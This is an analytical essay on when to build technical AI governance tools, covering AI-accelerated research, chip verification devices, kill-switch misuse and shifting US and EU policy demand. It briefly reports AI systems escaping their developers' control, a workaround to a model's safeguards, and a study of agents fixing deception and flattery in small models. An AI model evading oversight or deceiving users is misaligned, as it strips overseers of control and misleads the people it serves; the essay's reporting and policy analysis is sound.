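METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled came from 11 weeks of work, including about 15 interviews with employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year.

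People who follow AI research closely had expected it to accelerate less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A funder who plans a four-year project assuming that research will continue at its current pace will probably be wrong.

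Still, a doubling of research speed is far too small for a team that starts when the window opens. A four-year project would take two years, and finishing it in a three-month window would require research to go 16 times as fast. METR also measured progress on well-defined tasks at a company with enormous computing resources, which is weak evidence of how fast a nonprofit could design a tamper-proof box.

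*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is closer to the work a governance team does. They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery of users. Teams of five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults.

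The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents with a human idea did not affect how well they did.

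The contest favoured the agents in two ways. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

The more important limit for governance work is that every fault already had several good tests. When the agents trained against only one test, the results didn't generalise, and few verification problems have even one good test. A team could build a test for whether software can tell a training run from other work using the traffic between chips, because the right answer is known. It is much harder to test how well a device would resist a foreign intelligence service, or whether Beijing would accept it.

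This suggests that people can help now by turning open problems into tasks that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. For example, a shared collection of recorded chip traffic from a mix of honest and dishonest jobs would let thousands of agents work on detecting the dishonest ones as soon as anyone wanted to pay to run the agents.

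### What AI can't hurry

As AI speeds up computation and analysis in other sciences, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The 637 American and British scientists surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's news report on the study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, draws the same contrast. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

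The figures are scientists' own estimates, and most of the scientists don't build monitoring equipment. But a verification device goes through similar stages. The table shows a hypothetical four-year project in which AI does the desk work ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Stage (invented durations) | Now | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code, simulation and analysis | 24 months | 2.4 months |
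| Making and installing the devices | 12 months | 12 months |
| Field trials | 6 months | 6 months |
| Review by each government's experts | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 48 months | 26.4 months |

Speeding up half the work tenfold makes the whole project less than twice as fast. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the project would still take two years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the project takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its original time.

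AI will probably shorten the other stages somewhat, for instance by finding design faults before a factory makes the first device. Chip production is the hardest to shorten, because a new security feature can only be added in the next chip design, which factories then have to produce. Field trials take time because some faults appear only after months of heat, dust and careless handling.

Mutual trust may take the longest to build. Government experts have to satisfy themselves that a device contains no hidden function, and a design written by an American company's AI model would give Chinese experts another worry. They could check it with their own models, but they would then have to trust those models to find a deliberately hidden fault. Chen and colleagues cite a related warning that automated research is most dangerous where people can't easily judge the results, because errors go unnoticed.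 The Group of Scientific Experts took two decades, and its work also produced specialists from rival countries who knew one another's methods.

A team that had finished the slow stages before a window opened would just fit the remaining 2.4 months of desk work into a three-month window. Not all of these stages can be done early, because nobody can test a device that hasn't been designed. But a team can try out simple sensors in a real data centre, find a site for a neutral computing cluster, or get experts from two countries to agree on what would count as a successful attack. These are better uses of the next few years than polishing software that AI may soon write in a week.

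Waiting is also risky because the same acceleration that shortens research could bring the crisis forward. Mowshowitz thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from improving itself without much human help. The best research models may also be unreleased and held by the companies that the tool is meant to oversee, so a governance team can't be sure of having them when it needs them.

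### Keeping a tool ready

A finished tool loses value the longer it goes unused. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, and a device that reads the traffic between today's chips may not fit the connections of the next generation. Tests become too easy, and attackers find ways around protocols. If the tool in the worked example lost a third of its value before a window opened, building it now would yield 2 instead of 4. Upkeep of 0.4 a year for ten years would cancel the original expected gain of 4.

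People are also hard to keep on standby. Engineers who finish a device and see nobody use it will take other jobs, and the project will lose much of what they know about the device's weaknesses. The test ban's monitoring network has avoided this by running continuously, which costs more than $100 million a year.

Some tools go out of date faster than others. A measurement tied to one chip's wiring may last two years, while a method for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it, or an agreed procedure for inspecting a sealed building, could last for decades. When the political opportunity to use these tools seems distant, a funder should support the longer-lasting work first and leave chip-specific work until later. Regular small trials would show what has stopped working and give the team a reason to stay together.

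### Who controls a finished tool

A tool can also do harm after it is finished, because the people who built it won't choose who uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. The danger is greatest for hardware that can switch a chip off as well as report on it. A government that could disable advanced chips anywhere might use that power to punish a company that criticised it or pressure an ally.

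Crises make bad measures politically possible as well as good ones. The alarm that makes a treaty possible could also make a government willing to monitor its own citizens' computing. In the worked example, a 10% chance of abuse causing 40 units of harm would cancel the expected gain of 4.

Chipmakers object to such controls even when the people using them are trustworthy. In the Nvidia blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls them and can turn them off.

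Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist controls on the chips it sells, but Reber's main example is fair. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and let officials decode them with stored keys. The next year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the officials' access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned the idea.

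Suspicion alone can also damage a tool. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. Such suspicion could spread to security features that might otherwise have supported a treaty one day.

Refusing to do the research wouldn't remove these dangers. A frightened government without a carefully designed tool may use a crude one, such as a ban on selling chips to whole countries or a hastily written order to install monitoring software. Early work gives engineers time to add safeguards. This argument holds only if governments adopt the version with the safeguards, and a government bent on abuse would try to remove them.

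Baker and colleagues propose checking only very large amounts of computing, using methods that keep models and data confidential. Both sides would inspect the monitoring devices and restrict what the devices could do. If a tool can enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it, several parties would have to approve any enforcement.

Limiting the checks to jobs that use thousands of chips protects ordinary users as long as the limit isn't lowered. If the limit is only a software setting, a later government could lower it. A device that physically can't read small jobs would be safer, though harder to build.

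How well shared approval prevents abuse depends on who the approvers are. Suppose three officials must all agree before anyone can disable a chip, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request. If they decide independently, an abusive request succeeds one time in a thousand. If one president appointed all three and they decide alike, it succeeds one time in ten. The same rule can also block justified requests. If each official independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting one, about 27% will fail.

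When a tool is still far from use, the simplest protection against misuse is to leave out the ability to enforce anything. A device that can only report may still leak secrets, but nobody can use it to shut down a rival's data centre or a critic's business. If governments later agreed on enforcement, they could add it, and each could insist on a veto before the enforcement hardware was built.

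## Working on what policymakers want now

Building early carries the risk that nobody will adopt the result. A team can avoid much of that risk by working on something a government has already asked for. The request may be a law that requires companies to run tests nobody has perfected, an agency's call for comments on draft guidelines, or an urgent question from an official.

### The case for following demand

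The most direct argument is that somebody will use the work. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined five policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and found that many of the technical tools the documents relied on didn't exist or didn't work well. The EU's AI Act asks developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but there is no agreed definition of fairness to test against. It also requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised methods, but for many risks no evaluation existed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs, but the government couldn't detect unreported ones. Closing a gap like these would help somebody meet a legal duty they already have.

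Users also help researchers find mistakes. A regulator that tries out a new test will soon find out if its staff can't run it or if a company's lawyers can successfully challenge it. A team working for a hypothetical treaty body may not discover such faults for years.

Working with officials also earns trust, which matters most in a crisis. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that its successor had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the necessary experts. Khan is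 not a neutral judge of a rival administration. But officials who have days to decide will probably listen to people they already know, and Amazon's warning seems to have strongly influenced the June decision.

Finally, current rules shape later ones. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but the same number is now in the laws of two states, so anyone who helped choose it had more influence than they could have expected.

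### Research as a product and research as training

In 2020, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described two models of how research has an impact. In the product model, the value of a project is its answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because everybody knows what the finished product is for. In the field-building model, a project also produces people who understand the subject, have a reputation and know one another, and it helps funders see which junior researchers are good. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these field-building benefits.

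Dafoe's main example is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard think ahead about them. But the negotiations depended on particular people, misunderstandings and technical details that nobody could have foreseen. Dafoe concluded that a plan for controlling AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that writing one would leave people better prepared to write another.

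Under the field-building model, a project loses less of its value when a rule is cancelled. If 80% of the value is in what the team learned and whom it met, only 20% is lost. The same is true of a tool for a treaty that never happens, so the model doesn't favour either strategy by itself. It implies that researchers should compare what they would gain from each. Work for an agency teaches people how officials make decisions and gives them a reputation in government, while work on a neglected problem may make them the only experts on it when it becomes urgent.

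Dafoe's 80% figure is an estimate from experience, and it doesn't justify a useless project. He thought most people would still do best to concentrate on producing good research, because that is how researchers learn and earn a reputation.

### What governments have asked for since 2023

| Measure | Technical work it called for | Status in December 2026 | Who can still use the work |
|---|---|---|---|
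| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Counting training compute, safety tests, reports on weight security | Revoked January 2025 | State regulators, the EU, the renamed US institute |
| US AI Safety Institute (announced November 2023) | Testing new models, writing guidelines for tests | Renamed in 2025 and again in 2026 | The same institute |
| EU AI Act (2024) and its code of practice (2025) | Evaluations, compute counts, incident reports | In force, though the Commission has proposed delaying some duties | EU regulators and developers |
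| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Shutdown methods, outside audits, safety plans | Vetoed September 2024 | Mainly users of safety plans, under SB 53 |
| US chip diffusion rule (January 2025) | Tracking chips, securing foreign data centres and weights | Rescinded May 2025 | Export officials, AI developers |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports | In effect since January 2026 | California and developers |
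| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | A secret test of hacking ability | In force, with an unpublished framework | US security agencies |
| Export controls on Anthropic (June 2026) | None specified | Models restored in July | – |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), seven months after Reuel and Soder's paper examined it as one of five documents. Most of the gaps they found in the order were not specific to it, since other governments also wanted to know how to test a model and protect its weights. Some of the same researchers later helped compile the catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance.

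Model testing at the AI Safety Institute, part of the American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the best example of how a technical task can survive a change of politics. In June 2025 the Trump administration decided to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its new mission puts more emphasis on foreign competitors and on guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, but still includes testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

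Under its first name, the institute tested a model before release with its British counterpart. Under its second, it evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to NIST's news pages, under its third it published draft guidelines on measuring uplift and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Someone who learned to run uplift trials in 2024 would have been useful to the institute under all three names.

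The centre has been much less stable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The story also says the centre stopped publishing its research, although the uplift draft shows it hasn't stopped entirely. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A researcher whose influence depended on one director's confidence would have had to rebuild that influence several times, even though the tests stayed in demand.

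The chip diffusion rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Two days before companies had to comply, the US government announced that it would rescind the rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the administration promised a replacement without making clear what it would be or when it would come. Software for tracking each country's quota lost its purpose, but ways to locate chips remained useful because Congress has been considering a bill that would require them.

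California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take, but it doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism. The veto therefore removed the most likely use for work on shutdown, while SB 53 provided a use for work on assessing capabilities about a year later. Interest in shutdown may be returning, since members of Congress have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

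The EU has been the steadiest source of demand. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the code of practice, published the month before, describes how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing a separate set of duties, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until December 2027 or later. Research on bias would still be useful after such a delay, but a small company that had hired staff to sell bias tests in 2026 might not survive it.

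### A request that researchers can't read

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how Trump began by freeing AI companies from government constraints but, fifteen months later, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for their most powerful models. He changed course because a new class of models was very good at finding security flaws in software. The order that followed, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any licensing requirement. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

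Ten days after the order, the government imposed the controls on Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called them a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies can't treat a framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the sequence it describes is hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to create a permit system.

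Demand for model testing is therefore strong in Washington, but most researchers can't see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in August and hadn't published it a month later. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. A team can guess that the NSA would like better tests of hacking ability, but it can't find out which of the existing tests fall short.

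### What became of compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are the best test of whether technical work stays useful after the rule that prompted it ends, because one government dropped its threshold while others kept or adopted theirs.

A threshold needs a way to count. For a standard language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

Operations ≈ 6 × weights × fragments of training text.

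Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text (tokens) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on twice as much text would put it well above the threshold. An outsider who doesn't know the model's size can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work.

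Biden's order also required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast enough networking. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of full speed, would take about 29 days to reach the order's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and less than three days to reach the EU's.

The order's number soon appeared in other rules. SB 1047 applied to models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train. The diffusion rule restricted exports of weights for unpublished models above the same figure. SB 53 also uses it and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, as nearly identical to SB 53 but with higher fines for repeat offences, of up to $3 million instead of $1 million.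 *Beyond Training* (2026) compares two rules, of which only the EU's is in force, so American compute thresholds now depend on the states.

That support isn't secure either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so that the government could challenge some of them in court (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order generally can't override state laws without an act of Congress. But in June a bipartisan group in Congress released a draft bill that would temporarily override some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

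Suppose three teams had responded to Biden's order in November 2023. One built a system for sending reports to the Commerce Department, another worked out how to count operations across all the stages of training, and a third studied how well compute predicts what a model can do. The reporting system would have been useless by February 2025. The counting method would still help companies comply with EU, California and New York law. The research on prediction would help those governments, and it would also show anyone considering a different measure what they would lose by dropping compute.

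Compute has become a worse measure of danger since 2023, so counting it accurately is less valuable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold is fixed, while the compute behind leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run would be only a tenth of the largest run twenty months later. A fixed threshold could therefore cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

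The thresholds also don't count inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer, without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, though some early proposals gave thresholds a larger role.

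Nobody can independently check the numbers either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says Biden's order showed that governments can run a reporting system, but that nobody tested the reports against a company determined to cheat. A developer could leave out a run, split it across several places or distil another company's model. The signed records of what chips ran would help with the first two.

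The June 2026 order defines covered models by what they can do and doesn't mention compute. OpenAI's perplexity proposal would also replace the count of operations with a measurement of the model. The second team's skills are still useful under the laws that count operations, but the third team's will be more useful if governments continue in this direction.

### Where demand misleads

Following demand suits short projects much better than long ones, because demand often changes faster than research can respond. If a request has a 30% chance of lapsing each year, it has a 70% chance of outlasting a one-year project but only a 24% chance of outlasting a four-year one. The 30% is invented, and a real rate can't be estimated from eight measures chosen for their prominence.

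Popular requests can also attract too many people. If five teams are already writing benchmarks for the same regulator, a sixth will probably add little. But agencies can badly need help even when their topic is crowded, so a researcher should check who is doing the specific task rather than how many people talk about the subject. Reuel and Soder's paper cites American data showing that under 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% into private companies. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

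Lobbying is a more serious problem, since companies help decide what officials ask for. AI laws often leave the details to technical standards, and Reuel and colleagues warn that the bodies writing those standards rely mainly on experts from the industry being regulated. This works well for making devices compatible, where everybody wants the same thing, but less well when a strict standard would cost the experts' employers money. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A request for better voluntary tests may reflect what the public needs or what companies prefer to a binding rule, and the researcher who answers it might not be able to tell which.

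But lobbying is also a reason for independent researchers to join standards committees. Companies already dominate these committees, and will control them completely if independent researchers stay away.

The most serious difficulty is that officials can't ask for help with a problem they haven't noticed. The June order concerned hacking because new models had just become good at it. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. The pact clearly needs verification tools, but so far nobody in the administration seems to have publicly asked for them.

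Policymakers don't ask some questions because the answers would be politically awkward. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how to verify that a system meets such a limit. A legislator who wrote down an acceptable yearly chance of disaster would have to defend the number. Researchers can study how to estimate the chance of disaster without waiting for a request, and regulators in any country could use the result.

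### What an institution can use

Researchers who ignore demand can easily build something no institution can use. At $250,000 a person, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for forty people, with nothing left for computers. It could not run a test that takes ten specialists two months for each new model, however good the science was. Other limits are harder to see from outside. An agency may have no legal right to the data a method needs, or it may have to publish its reasons even though the test works only if companies don't know what is in it.

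Officials also have to understand what they are using. Reuel and Soder's paper gives the example of the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the American aviation regulator didn't fully understand the risks of a piece of flight-control software, so they classified it as low-risk and it wasn't examined more closely. The software was later implicated in two fatal crashes. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. A sophisticated AI evaluation could fail in a similar way if the people who receive the results don't know what the test leaves out.

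Researchers can follow Critch's advice to anticipate what society will demand while still working with practitioners. A team building for a treaty can ask a former inspector how long an inspection lasts and what equipment customs officers allow. It can also give an early version to an agency that has the same problem on a smaller scale, which is the simplest way to combine the two strategies.

### Answering a request with a reusable tool

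Many projects have one part that solves a general problem and another that adapts the solution to a particular customer. A team can meet a current request while putting most of its effort into the general part.

| Present request | Reusable core | Part specific to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute counts for state laws | A tamper-evident record of training | The legal threshold and reporting form |
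| Uplift tests for an AI institute | Methods for drawing out ability and estimating error | The choice of dangerous tasks |
| Private audits of a company's model | Confidential evaluation software | The contract and the list of tests |
| Security advice for data centres | Limits on how fast data can leave | National rules on vetting staff |

When NIST asked for comments on the draft practices for benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a group at Princeton had recently studied how reliably AI agents behave. The group sent NIST the relevant findings in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The researchers had chosen their own question, and writing the comment probably took a small fraction of the time the research did. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST also sought comments on the security of AI data centres until 25 September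 2026, which gave teams working on weight security a similar opportunity.

The British AI institute has used software from the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential evaluation, and OpenMined has also signed a research agreement with the American centre. If that agreement leads to regular use, governments will pay for engineers to find and fix faults in the kind of software that two rival states would need.

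A tool built around a reusable core fits its first customer less well than a fully tailored one. Suppose a tailored tool is worth 10 while the request stands and nothing afterwards, and a reusable version is worth 8 at first and 6 afterwards. With the same 30% yearly chance that the request lapses, the expected value for a one-year project is 7.4 for the reusable version, slightly more than the tailored tool's 7. For a four-year project, the values are about 6.5 and 2.4. If the reusable version were worth only 2 after the request lapsed, tailoring would be better for the one-year project but still worse for the four-year one.

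Secrecy can prevent reuse altogether. A researcher who helps the NSA with its classified test may greatly benefit the country, but can't publish the method or offer it to the EU. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the standards. That would let more experts find mistakes, though the test itself would presumably stay secret.

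Building a tool for one government can also make another less willing to use it. CAISSI's mission includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. Chinese officials might distrust a tool from that centre as much as they would a chip tracker built for American export officials. Publishing the code or having a university or foreign partner maintain it helps, but neither removes the suspicion if the tool includes hardware that few people can inspect.

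A team can't always strengthen a tool later. A state regulator may accept a training record that is reliable only if the chip designer is honest, but a treaty inspector can't assume that honesty. Making the record reliable without it may mean starting again with different chips. Before designing anything, a team that hopes to serve both should write down what the inspector would need and find out whether a tool built for the regulator could be extended to provide it.

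Even a well-designed core tends to be neglected when other work has deadlines. The agency wants a report next month and the general problem has no due date, so after two years the team may have produced nothing but reports. A philanthropist can help by funding the core through a separate grant with its own milestones. For devices that only hostile states need, there may be no current request close enough to build on, so someone has to fund the work without one.
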